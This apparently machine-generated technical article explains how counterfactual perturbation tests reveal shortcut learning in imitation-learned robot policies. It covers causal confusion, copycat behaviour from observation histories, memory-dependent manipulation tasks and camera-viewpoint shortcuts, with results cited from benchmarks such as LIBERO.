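# Counterfactual perturbation tests for shortcuts in imitation-learned robot policies

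## What a shortcut is and how changing one factor can reveal it

Imitation learning trains a robot to reproduce recorded demonstrations. A person steers a robot arm through a task, such as picking up a cup, while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. A neural network then learns to produce the commands from the images, and the function it learns is the robot's policy. A policy can take a shortcut, which means it completes the task by relying on the wrong cue. For example, it might reach for a spot beside a bowl because the cup always stood there in the demonstrations. A counterfactual perturbation test looks for shortcuts by changing one factor in the policy's input, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes when it should and stays the same otherwise.

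The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. The demonstrations supply pairs of an observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took at that moment, and training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the summed error small:

$$\min_\pi \sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_t),\, a_t\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the predicted action is from the demonstrated one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method to 1964.

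Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained further to output robot actions. Google DeepMind introduced the term with its RT-2 model in 2023. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) divides the typical input into three parts: camera images, a written instruction, and the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. Any of these inputs can carry a misleading cue. The output is usually a "chunk", a short run of future actions.

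### How the right action can come from the wrong evidence

The error in the formula depends only on the predicted action. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) observe in *PerturBot* that behaviour cloning rewards agreement with the demonstrated action, "not the evidence used to predict it". The cup and the bowl are an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on visual imitation learning. If the cup stands next to a bowl in every demonstration of making coffee, a policy can find the cup by finding the bowl, and it will grasp the cup in every training scene. More demonstrations with the same layout would not help, because "go to the cup" and "go to the place beside the bowl" would still produce the same reach.

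Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give the problem a general form. Let $u$ stand for the factors that determine the correct action, such as the instruction and the position of the target, and $v$ for everything else, such as the background or the camera angle. Some process $g$ generates the observation from both, $x = g(u, v)$, but the correct action $y$ depends only on $u$:

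$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid u)$$

In the training data, however, $u$ and $v$ are not independent:

$$p_{\text{train}}(u, v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\, p_{\text{train}}(v)$$

So $v$ also predicts the action, though it has no part in determining it. A policy has learned a shortcut if its output still depends on $v$ when $u$ is held fixed, that is, if $\pi(y \mid x) \neq \pi(y \mid u)$.

In one set-up from Xing and colleagues, every demonstration from camera viewpoint A goes with instruction C, and every demonstration from viewpoint B goes with instruction D. A policy that reads the instruction fits this data perfectly, and so does a policy that uses only the camera viewpoint. The two policies would act differently if viewpoint A were paired with instruction D, or B with C, but the training set contains neither pairing. The dependence between viewpoint and instruction can also be partial, and Xing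 and colleagues measure its strength as mutual information. The data fit both rules equally well only when the dependence is complete.

A good policy has to take even an "irrelevant" factor like viewpoint into account to work out $u$ from $x$, because the viewpoint affects where the cup appears in the image, though it doesn't affect where the cup stands. The definition allows this, since it requires only that the final action not vary with $v$ when $u$ is fixed. A policy that fails from an unfamiliar angle has taken a shortcut if it treated the angle as a sign of which task to do, but it may instead just be bad at locating cups from that angle.

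Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give an older and broader definition, based on results, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They call a shortcut any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. A policy can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose a robot's reach shifts by a centimetre when somebody moves the bowl, but the gripper still closes on the cup. The policy depends on $v$, so Xing and colleagues would count this as a shortcut, even though nothing has failed. A test has to compare actions to detect it, because the success count stays the same.

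### What an ordinary test score leaves open

Researchers usually test a learned rule on new examples from the same source as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues show the limit of this test with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules would sort these pictures correctly: by shape, by number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so the network's good score on those pictures doesn't show which rule it learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other places, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned location.

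Testing on held-out demonstrations can also miss a shortcut. De Haan and colleagues describe a driving policy whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that brakes when it sees the light will agree with the human driver even on recordings it has never seen, because the light and the brake go together there too. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, the score provides a little information about the shortcut. For example, if five demonstrations in a hundred break the pairing, a policy that relies wholly on the light loses about five percentage points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary error.

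Robotics researchers mostly score policies by rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, rather than by agreement with stored data. The difficulty remains if the test scenes copy the training scenes, as they nearly do in *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the field's most widely reported benchmark. It has 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with a written instruction, a scene, a distribution of starting positions, a success condition (for example, the bowl is on the plate) and 50 human demonstrations. Three suites of ten tasks vary the spatial layout, the objects and the goals, and a fourth suite holds 90 short tasks and ten long ones. LIBERO was built to study lifelong learning, or whether a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge across them. VLA researchers instead commonly train on 40 of the tasks, the three small suites plus the ten long tasks,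 and then test on the same 40 from 50 starting states each, for 2,000 rollouts in all.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that training and test have the same instruction, visual surroundings, set of objects and success condition. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts they call visually imperceptible. Anything that accompanied the right action in the demonstrations therefore also accompanies it in the test.

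Two small networks without language encoders score well under these conditions. Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026), in *MINERVA*, replaced language with a number for each of the 40 tasks. Their network of 0.54 million parameters succeeded in 95.1% of rollouts, while VLAs with billions of parameters score in the high nineties and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0%. When they scrambled the assignment of numbers to tasks, a slightly larger version fell from 96.75% to near chance, so the network did use the number, but only to select one of 40 known routines. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, got between 92.4% and 100% on the four groups of tasks with a 90-million-parameter network. Liu and colleagues had already found in 2023 that language embeddings of the task descriptions did no better than embeddings of bare task numbers.

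None of this proves that the large models rely on shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that a candidate can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing such a test is no evidence that someone can drive, though many people who pass drive well. Likewise, a LIBERO score doesn't show whether a model relies on a shortcut. Finding out requires a case in which the cue no longer indicates the correct action.

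### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

An experimenter can create such a case by intervening. In causal inference, an intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the rest of the system alone. De Haan and colleagues apply this idea to the brake light. Switching the light on or off independently of the brake does not change the expert driver's behaviour, which shows that the light does not cause the braking. A trained policy's response to the same intervention shows whether the policy depends on the light.

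A task-preserving edit changes the input but not the correct action. A task-changing edit changes the correct action in a known way. An experimenter can make one of each with the cup and the bowl, and three hypothetical policies would respond as follows.

| Policy | Move the bowl, leave the cup (task-preserving) | Move the cup, leave the bowl (task-changing) |
|---|---|---|
| Locates the cup | Same reach: correct | Reach follows the cup: correct |
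| Locates the bowl | Reach follows the bowl: wrong | Same reach: wrong |
| Ignores the camera and repeats a memorised reach | Same reach: correct | Same reach: wrong |

The bottom row shows why both kinds of test are needed. A policy that doesn't use its images gives the same action for every image, so it passes every task-preserving visual test, such as new lighting, new backgrounds or stray objects. With only those tests, it would look perfectly robust. This case is plausible because a memorised reach might succeed quite often where the target barely moves between demonstrations, as in LIBERO.

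Task-changing edits are not enough by themselves either. A policy that reacts to any edit will also change its action when the cup moves, so the test has to check whether the action changed in the right direction and by the right amount. In *PerturBot*, Liu and colleagues call edits that preserve the task "null" and edits that change it "causal". They combine the policy's responses to both kinds in a score, GroundFscore, that is high only if both responses are right.

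Each edit must also affect the task as intended. Adding an object is a task-preserving edit if the object is clear of the arm's path. If the object blocks the grasp, the correct action becomes a detour, so a policy that changes course is acting correctly.

A failure is easier to explain when only one factor has changed. A trial in an unfamiliar kitchen changes the light, furniture, camera position and crockery at once, so it is a fair way to estimate how the robot will do in unfamiliar kitchens but doesn't show which change caused a failure. Even a change of one factor can be ambiguous if it creates conditions absent from the training data. Jiang and colleagues raise this concern about LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, two benchmarks that alter LIBERO's scenes and instructions. They note that a drop in performance might reflect weak generalisation rather than a shortcut fitted to LIBERO.

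Jiang and colleagues' own tests stay within the range of the training data. One uses a block-stacking task in SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot set-ups. The official test starts the blocks on the table, but the training demonstrations also include blocks that rest on other blocks. When they started the blocks on a support and kept the instruction, camera and robot the same, the policy X-VLA fell from 172 successes in 288 rollouts to 90. A weaker policy, CogACT-Base, did not drop (60 successes on the official test and 64 with the support). The researchers suggest that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so a policy tuned to this test may come to rely on every block sitting on the table. This shortcut is plausible, but the experiment shows only the drop, not its cause. The cleanest design recombines familiar values, as with viewpoint A and instruction D above, so that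 only the pairing is new.

### Comparing actions and comparing outcomes

A tester can apply an edit offline or during a rollout. An offline test feeds the policy a stored observation and an edited copy, then compares the two predicted actions without moving a robot. It isolates the effect of the edit well and is easy enough to repeat at every stage of training. Many VLAs generate actions from random noise, so their actions vary slightly even when the input is identical. *PerturBot* (Liu et al.) uses the same noise for both observations in a pair so that this variation isn't mistaken for a response to the edit. An offline test cannot show whether a difference in predicted actions would affect the robot's success at the task. In a rollout, each action affects the next image, so the robot may correct a small deviation a moment later, or the deviation may grow until the gripper misses.

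Rollouts show the outcome but give a coarser measurement, and they are most informative in pairs. In a hypothetical test, a tester runs a policy twice from each of 100 starting states, once in the original scene and once with an edit that preserves the task.

| | Succeeds with the edit | Fails with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without the edit** | 60 | 30 |
| **Fails without the edit** | 5 | 5 |

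The number of successful rollouts falls from 90 to 65. These totals give only the net loss of 25, which would be the same if the edit had broken 25 rollouts and rescued none, or broken 35 and rescued ten. Comparing the rollouts in pairs shows that the edit broke a third of those that had succeeded (30 of 90) and rescued five that had failed. An edit that broke 30 rollouts and rescued another 30 would leave the success rate unchanged.

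An irrelevant edit has no obvious way to help, so the five gains need explaining. The edit may help in some scenes, or the policy may be erratic and would have succeeded on a second try without it. Jiang and colleagues note that rollouts do not repeat exactly even in simulation, so the unedited condition should be run twice to count how many outcomes change without an edit. If five successes become failures between those runs, about five of the 30 losses are probably noise too.

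McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs that disagree. If the edit made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, and at least 25 disagreements in total, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) gives the statistic as

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(30 - 5 - 1)^2}{35} \approx 16.5$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005. With fewer disagreements an exact binomial calculation takes its place. The test assumes that the pairs are independent. A hundred pairs made up of 20 starting states with five repeats each contain less information than a hundred different starts, and *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) warns that treating repeats as independent can make the probability look too small.

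Real data show the same structure. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 8,000 pairs of trials for each of 14 policies. Both trials in a pair start from the same state and follow the same actions until a change, such as a shifted camera or a relocated target, is made in one of them. Some of these changes preserve the task and others do not, so the totals measure disruption in general and not shortcuts. The policy MolmoAct2 succeeded in both trials in 5,091 pairs, only in the unchanged trial in 1,336, and only in the changed trial in 264. Its success rate fell by 13.4 points, but it failed in 20.8% of the cases it had solved without the change. SmolVLA, a smaller model, was not the most robust of the 14 policies even though its success rate fell the least, by 11.0 points. It had solved only 26.1% of the cases without the change, and it failed in 56.1% of those once the change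 was made.

On physical robots, using the same starting positions does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting robot data, cites a policy that went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in eight on the same starting positions after an unrelated change to the lab. A tester who ran all the unedited trials before the change and all the edited ones after it could have blamed the edit for the drop, so *Mulligan* alternates the conditions it compares within a single session.

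## Observation history: policies that repeat the previous action

De Haan and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that giving an imitation-learned driving policy more information can make it drive worse, even if it matches the recorded demonstrations more closely. This can happen when the policy sees the last few camera images as well as the current one, although the earlier images help show how fast the car is moving, which a single image cannot.

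They took their most informative figures from an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and co-workers, who trained two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical, but only one received the car's own recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
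| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The spread is wide (6.49 ± 5.72 collisions against 3.38 ± 2.55), but all three driving measures favour the policy that knew less.

### Causal confusion

The dashboard brake light shows how this can happen. In the demonstrations, the light comes on when the driver brakes, but once the policy is in control, the light depends on the policy's own actions. If the light is off, the policy doesn't brake, so the light stays off. If someone covers the dashboard, the policy has to decide when to brake from the view of the road. The term "causal confusion" for this kind of mistake comes from the paper's title.

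To test the problem illustrated by the dashboard, de Haan and colleagues added a similar cue to five standard control tasks: MountainCar, where a weak car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the policy's input included the previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit drawn on the game screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were the same in both versions.

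Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When run on the task, however, the policies with the extra cue either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the cue had lower held-out error but scored worse in the game.

Recorded data alone could not have shown that the previous action was a misleading cue. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two variables that determined the next action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with it. Ranking the inputs by how well they predict the expert would put the previous action above one of the true causes. A standard remedy is to measure how much information each variable adds about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. All three variables then fell below 0.03 bits, so this method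 would have discarded the true causes too.

De Haan and colleagues intervened instead. Each of $n$ input variables either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, which gives $2^n$ possible causal graphs. They trained one network to act under any of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

Here $G$ is a list of ones and zeros, one per variable, and multiplying the input $X$ by it erases every variable marked zero. The network also receives $G$, which distinguishes an erased variable from one whose value is zero. The researchers ran the policy under different choices of $G$, recorded each episode's total reward, and used linear regression to estimate how much each variable helped. Choices that had earned more reward came up more often in later episodes. In a second method, the researchers asked the expert what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagreed most.

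In MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward found the correct graph after tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it restored the policy's performance to that of one trained without the digit, although the network that compressed the screen into separate variables reduced performance somewhat in both cases. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. The search also needs separate variables to switch off. When the researchers used a random rotation to mix the MountainCar variables, the reward fell from −137 to −145 under the first method and from −140 to −165 under the second.

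A robot's camera images don't come as a list of separate variables, which limits the method. The experiments also did not show how often a policy would find such a cue if a researcher had not put it there.

### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied policies that aren't given the previous action but can infer it from the last two observations. In their example, a driver brakes for a long time at a red light, then accelerates when it turns green. Suppose a recording has 60 steps of braking followed by 40 of driving. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. It will score nearly as well on new recordings, because they also contain few changes. But when the policy drives the car, the previous action is always "brake", so the car never starts moving.

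This requires the expert's actions to be strongly correlated over time and the observations to reveal the previous action. Both conditions are common. In CARLA100, a set of 100 hours of simulated driving, the squared change in steering and acceleration from one step to the next is below 0.001 for 68.8% of steps and at least 0.1 for only 9.0% (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*).

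To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions, without any observations. A policy that repeats its own actions should be easier to predict than the expert. They used six simulated bodies from the MuJoCo physics simulator and hid the velocities so that the policies had a reason to use history. The imitators were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks, with a prediction error about eight times smaller in Hopper and 38 times smaller in Humanoid. Across the tasks, the policies with the most predictable actions tended to earn the least reward. A two-legged walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some copies of a running robot never started to move.

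An imitator's actions might be predictable because it moves more smoothly than its teacher, so predictability doesn't prove copying. Removing the cue gives better evidence. Wen and colleagues trained the policy against a second network, which was trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. This pushed the policy to drop unneeded information about that action. The walker's reward rose from 592 to 929, and to 1,296 when a further penalty limited how much information the features could carry, compared with 2,428 for the expert.

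Even the copycat walker did better than one that saw only a single observation (363). History helped in five of the six tasks because the policy could not estimate velocity without it. A policy can therefore use history both to estimate velocity and to repeat the previous action, and removing the history would prevent both.

Chuang and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of observation history without the policy copying its previous action. Their policy has two branches. One takes the whole history and learns to predict the *change* in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$, which copying the previous action does not help it predict. The other takes the current image and the first branch's features, and outputs the action. In dense traffic in the CARLA driving simulator, an ordinary policy given one image averaged 13.1 successful episodes, one given a history of images averaged 34.1, and the two-branch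 policy averaged 52.0. In many of the ordinary history policy's failures, the car stopped for an obstacle and never started again, as in the red-light pattern.

### Editing the past and keeping the present

Chuang and colleagues also ran a direct counterfactual test. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep driving, then replaced every past image with a copy of the current one. The present scene was unchanged, but the edited history showed a car standing still. If $\tilde{o}_t$ is the original history, $v$ the car's speed and $N$ a count of cases, the error rate is

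$$\frac{N\big(v>0,\ \pi(\tilde{o}_t)>0,\ \pi(o_t,\dots,o_t)=0\big)}{N\big(v>0,\ \pi(\tilde{o}_t)>0\big)}$$

which is the share of "drive" decisions that turn into "stop". The ordinary history policy stopped in 40.88% of cases. A policy whose training gave extra weight to moments of sudden change stopped in 22.96%, and the two-branch policy in 16.18%.

This is strong evidence of copying, but some of those stops may have been reasonable. In a frozen history, a vehicle that is pulling away looks parked, and braking behind a parked vehicle is correct. The test also treats the policy's original decision to drive as correct. Both problems affect all three policies, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

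Whether an edit to history preserves the correct action depends on what the task needs from the past.

| Edit to the past | The correct action stays the same if | Information it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or mask frames | the present shows everything the decision needs | speed, hidden objects, which steps are done |
| Freeze: repeat the current frame | the decision does not depend on movement | all evidence of movement |
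| Shuffle the frames | order does not matter | direction of movement, order of events |
| Replace with a different past that calls for the same action | always, by design | little, if the new past is realistic |
| Replace with a past that calls for a different action | never: this is a task-changing edit | the original evidence, on purpose |

The first three edits can therefore make a good policy fail. For example, a robot that has to count scoops cannot know the count once its memory is cleared, so its failure would not reveal a shortcut. These edits can also create sequences that never occur in training. The last two edits make the correct answer clear, but they are harder to construct because the tester needs two complete and plausible histories that end in the same present.

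### The same second of driving with a different goal

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) introduced a benchmark that reverses the design by keeping the past fixed and changing what the car is supposed to do next. They tested planners, which take a map and the recorded positions of vehicles and output a path to follow. They objected that earlier remedies for copying had mostly been evaluated on the original recordings, where the future follows closely from the past.

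The scenarios come from the Waymo Open Dataset of real driving, and each starts with one second of recorded motion. From the car's position at the end of that second, a search through the lane map lists possible routes made of lane changes, left turns, right turns and stretches straight ahead. Each lane change adds 5 penalty points and any other move adds 1, and the search drops routes with more than 10 points to rule out erratic driving. Each remaining route gets a goal at the same distance as the one in the recording, and the procedure merges goals within 2.5 metres of each other. This turned 3,888 recorded scenarios (Test4k) into about 9,096 (Causality9k), with several goals for the same second of history.

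The planner then drives in simulation, where its own choices determine what it sees next. Other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car in front. A run succeeds if the car gets within two metres of the goal. Failed runs are classed as collisions, leaving the road, or getting stuck. The imitation planner, MTR, proposes six paths and normally takes the most probable. Since that path may be unrelated to the new goal, Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that takes the path ending nearest the goal. A third planner combined MTR's features with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to increase a reward.

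| Planner | Scenarios | Reached goal | Collided | Left road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, most probable path | Test4k | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation, most probable path | Causality9k | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| Imitation, path nearest the goal | Causality9k | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | Test4k | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
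| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | Causality9k | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

Reinforcement learning alone reached the goal in about 4% of runs on either set. Even replaying the human driver's path succeeded in only 82.3% of Test4k runs, because the simulated traffic behaved differently than in the recording.

MTR is not given the goal, which explains its drop from 51.0% to 20.6% more simply than copying does. It predicts where a car will probably go from the car's past motion, its neighbours and the map. Choosing the predicted path nearest the goal is a fairer test, but Zhou and colleagues give no Test4k result for that version, so the size of its drop is unknown. The new goals may also be harder to reach, since they can require a turn that the real driver was not preparing for.

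The combined planner held up much better when the goals changed, falling only from 58.0% to 49.6%. It received the goal as an input, which probably explains part of its advantage. It was also more dangerous on Causality9k, where stuck runs almost disappeared but collisions and departures from the road together rose from 24.5% to 49.1%. The benchmark shows that an imitation planner that does well on typical routes can do poorly on unusual ones, but it can't measure how much of that weakness comes from repeating past motion, because it never changes the past motion.

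### Robot arms that need to remember

Some manipulation tasks require history. In the Put Back task, a robot takes a block from one of several trays and must later return it to the same tray. By then all the trays are empty, so the camera image is the same whichever tray the block came from. History is therefore part of $u$, the factors that determine the correct action, and a policy that ignored it would be wrong.

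Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, built pairs of histories that end in an identical present but call for different trays. They gave the policy each memory in turn, with the same random seed, and checked whether its action headed for the right tray. The main policy they tested, Mem-0, had completed all 20 ordinary Put Back trials. In the paired test, its action changed with the memory in all 64 pairs, and it chose the correct tray 72.9% of the time. But it was right for both histories under all three random seeds in only 20 of them. The errors clustered at one tray, where it was correct 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% at each of the others.

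In another task, the robot swaps two identical blocks. The action changed in all 24 pairs, yet the robot headed for the same tray whichever memory it had. Measuring only whether the action changed would have suggested that the policy used its memory, but the direction of the change showed that the memory had no effect on the choice of tray.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the memory during rollouts of Mem-0 and a second policy, BridgeVLA++. When they restored the robot's own history, the two policies succeeded in 47 and 48 of 48 rollouts. When they inserted a history from an episode with a different target, all 96 rollouts failed by going to that episode's target. Both policies can therefore follow their memories, although Mem-0 does so unreliably at some decisions. As a control, the researchers gave Mem-0 histories containing one of two irrelevant detours. Its accuracy was nearly the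 same with each (75.3% and 75.7%), as it should be when an edit doesn't change the task.

The results were much weaker on a physical two-armed robot. With a retrained version of Mem-0, the robot selected the correct tray in only 6 of 32 Put Back attempts and made no clear selection in 19. Changing the random seed moved the predicted joint positions by 0.0674 radians, while changing the memory moved them by 0.0076, so an unpaired comparison could easily have missed the effect of memory.

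*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) edited the video history of a VLA and got a cleaner result. In a simulated task that requires remembering a colour, masking the frames that showed the colour made the policy choose the wrong colour, but masking irrelevant frames left its output unchanged. A tester would hope for this pattern, and the policy showed it even though the training data contained no edited histories.

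### Whether current policies still copy

Many of the best-performing robot policies take as input only the current image, or that image and one recent one, so they have little history to copy from. The robot's readings of its own joints can still cause a related problem. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) describes policies that relied on these readings so heavily that they overfitted to the demonstrated paths. Training policies without them raised average success from 0% to 85% when the height of the scene changed, and from 6% to 64% when objects moved horizontally. The image-only policies used wide-angle cameras on both wrists, which a robot needs in order to act without readings of its own position.

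VLAs that receive past images may make little use of them. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested two versions of Octo and one of CronusVLA offline by replacing the internal features of each model's history with those from another episode. Octo relied more on history when the current frame was completely black, but partial occlusion and blur made no significant difference. CronusVLA used history routinely and relied on it less when the current frame was black. When the frames were shuffled, the contribution of history was about zero in both families, which suggests that neither uses the order of events. The models are small, with at most half a billion parameters. The past images in the test also showed almost nothing that the current image didn't, so ignoring them was reasonable in that setting.

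How much a policy relies on its previous actions also depends on how it generates actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test on two kinds of policy. Regression policies, which output a single best guess, were still more predictable from their previous actions than the human demonstrators were. But the actions of diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action, depended on earlier ones 10 to 100 times more weakly than the demonstrators' did. Training the diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones raised this dependence close to the human level and improved success rates.

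Observation histories can still mislead diffusion policies. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained these policies with and without a history of images on four real-world tasks that require memory. History lowered success from 40% to 25% in a task of moving two handfuls of marshmallows, and from 11.1% to zero in a search through drawers. It raised success from zero to 5% in a mug task and from 6.5% to 21% in a puzzle. In the marshmallow task, the policy with history sometimes made the dropping motion after an empty grasp, or tried to grasp again after it had succeeded. It was replaying the sequence of a demonstration, a longer version of the copycat error.

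Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations covering too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations by skilled operators include few of the fumbles that will appear in the robot's own history. Their simulated password task supports this explanation. They added a training objective that made the policy's image encoder predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, which is the information the policy needed to remember. The predictions became more accurate on new demonstrations, but on the policy's own rollouts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. Predicting longer chunks of actions reduced the problem. One likely reason is that the previous action is a poor predictor of the next fifty actions, even though it predicts the next one well.

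Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more optimistic about long histories. They trained nearly 200 policies in simulation on histories of up to 80 steps, varying the task, the amount of data and the network. Longer histories did no harm on a simple lifting task at any amount of data. They lowered success on two harder tasks when data was scarce, but the gap shrank with more demonstrations. A policy with a 92-step history also did well on a version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations. A diffusion transformer, which Sobol Mark and colleagues also used, did far worse than the other two networks compared. The choice of network may therefore explain part of the disagreement, as may differences in the robots and scenes.

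Agarwal and colleagues found that the long-history policies usually failed because they handled the object poorly. Policies that moved a block to the centre and back mostly returned it to the right place. The researchers suspect overfitting to a small dataset, and they note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies. The evidence so far suggests that the original error, repeating the last action, is mainly a problem for regression policies. But recent diffusion policies can still replay a whole demonstrated sequence, at least when demonstrations are few.

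## Camera viewpoint: breaking the pairings seen in training

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) collects over a million recorded robot episodes from many separate projects. Xing and colleagues took three policies trained on OXE and told them, in simulation, to put a spoon on a towel, a task from a part of OXE called Bridge. All three tried to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task found only in another part, RT-1. Some other cue evidently outweighed the instruction, but Bridge and RT-1 differ in robot, camera, background and objects all at once, so the mistake doesn't show which of these the policies relied on.

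Xing and colleagues then built small datasets in which they controlled the cue. With a real robot arm and two fixed cameras, they recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, using only the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on a plate, using only the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on these demonstrations and then swapped the pairings, giving it the snack-bag instruction with the left camera's view and the tissue-bag instruction with the right camera's. π0 often reached for the bag that had been paired with that camera in training.

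### Why a swapped pairing is better evidence than a new view

The simpler test in LIBERO-Plus moves the camera somewhere new and counts the failures, but these may only mean that the policy is bad at locating objects from the new angle. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that policies often infer the camera's position from the table and floor. When they randomly moved the robot relative to the table, and the table relative to the floor, the policy ACT did worse on all six simulated tasks. Giving ACT the camera's position as an input raised its success on a lifting task from 33.6% to 60.6%.

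The swapped test uses only camera views seen in training, and the policy's mistakes are easier to interpret. A policy that can't locate objects should miss in various ways, but one that uses the camera view to choose its task should go for one particular wrong object. Xing and colleagues therefore measured both how often the robot completed the requested task and how far it reverted to the task paired with that view in training.

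Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, ran both kinds of test on the same policy. They trained a VLA on ten LIBERO tasks, five seen only from camera angles of 10° to 25° and five seen only from 55° to 70°. It succeeded in 68% of rollouts with the trained pairings, 22% from an unseen angle midway between the two ranges, and none with the pairings swapped. The drop at the midpoint could have several causes. The swapped test is much more informative, because 73% of the time the policy carried out a task from the other group, which it had seen from that range of angles in training.

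A policy can also do badly in the swapped test without taking the shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two LIBERO tasks and an automatic scoring rule. A rollout counts as a shortcut if the gripper is nearer to the wrong bowl location when it first closes. They trained each model three times and ran 40 rollouts per pairing for each trained copy.

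| Policy | Success, trained pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut rate, swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

SmolVLA's success fell by 52 points, although the scoring rule recorded no shortcuts. Judged by this drop alone, SmolVLA would look almost as dependent on the viewpoint as π0.

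### How much the viewpoint reveals about the task

Xing and colleagues used information theory to describe the datasets that make this shortcut possible. As before, $u$ stands for the factors that determine the correct action and $v$ for the rest, here the viewpoint. The entropy $H$ measures how varied a factor is, in bits, and the mutual information $I(u,v)$ measures how much one factor reveals about the other. Their normalised version is

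$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each completely determines the other.

Suppose a dataset has two halves that share no tasks and no viewpoints. It takes one bit to say which half an example came from, so each factor's entropy in the whole dataset is its average entropy within the halves plus one:

$$H(u) = \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2} + 1, \qquad H(v) = \frac{H(v_1)+H(v_2)}{2} + 1$$

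The viewpoint reveals which half an example came from and nothing else about the task, so $I(u,v)$ is exactly 1 bit. Substituting these values gives

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

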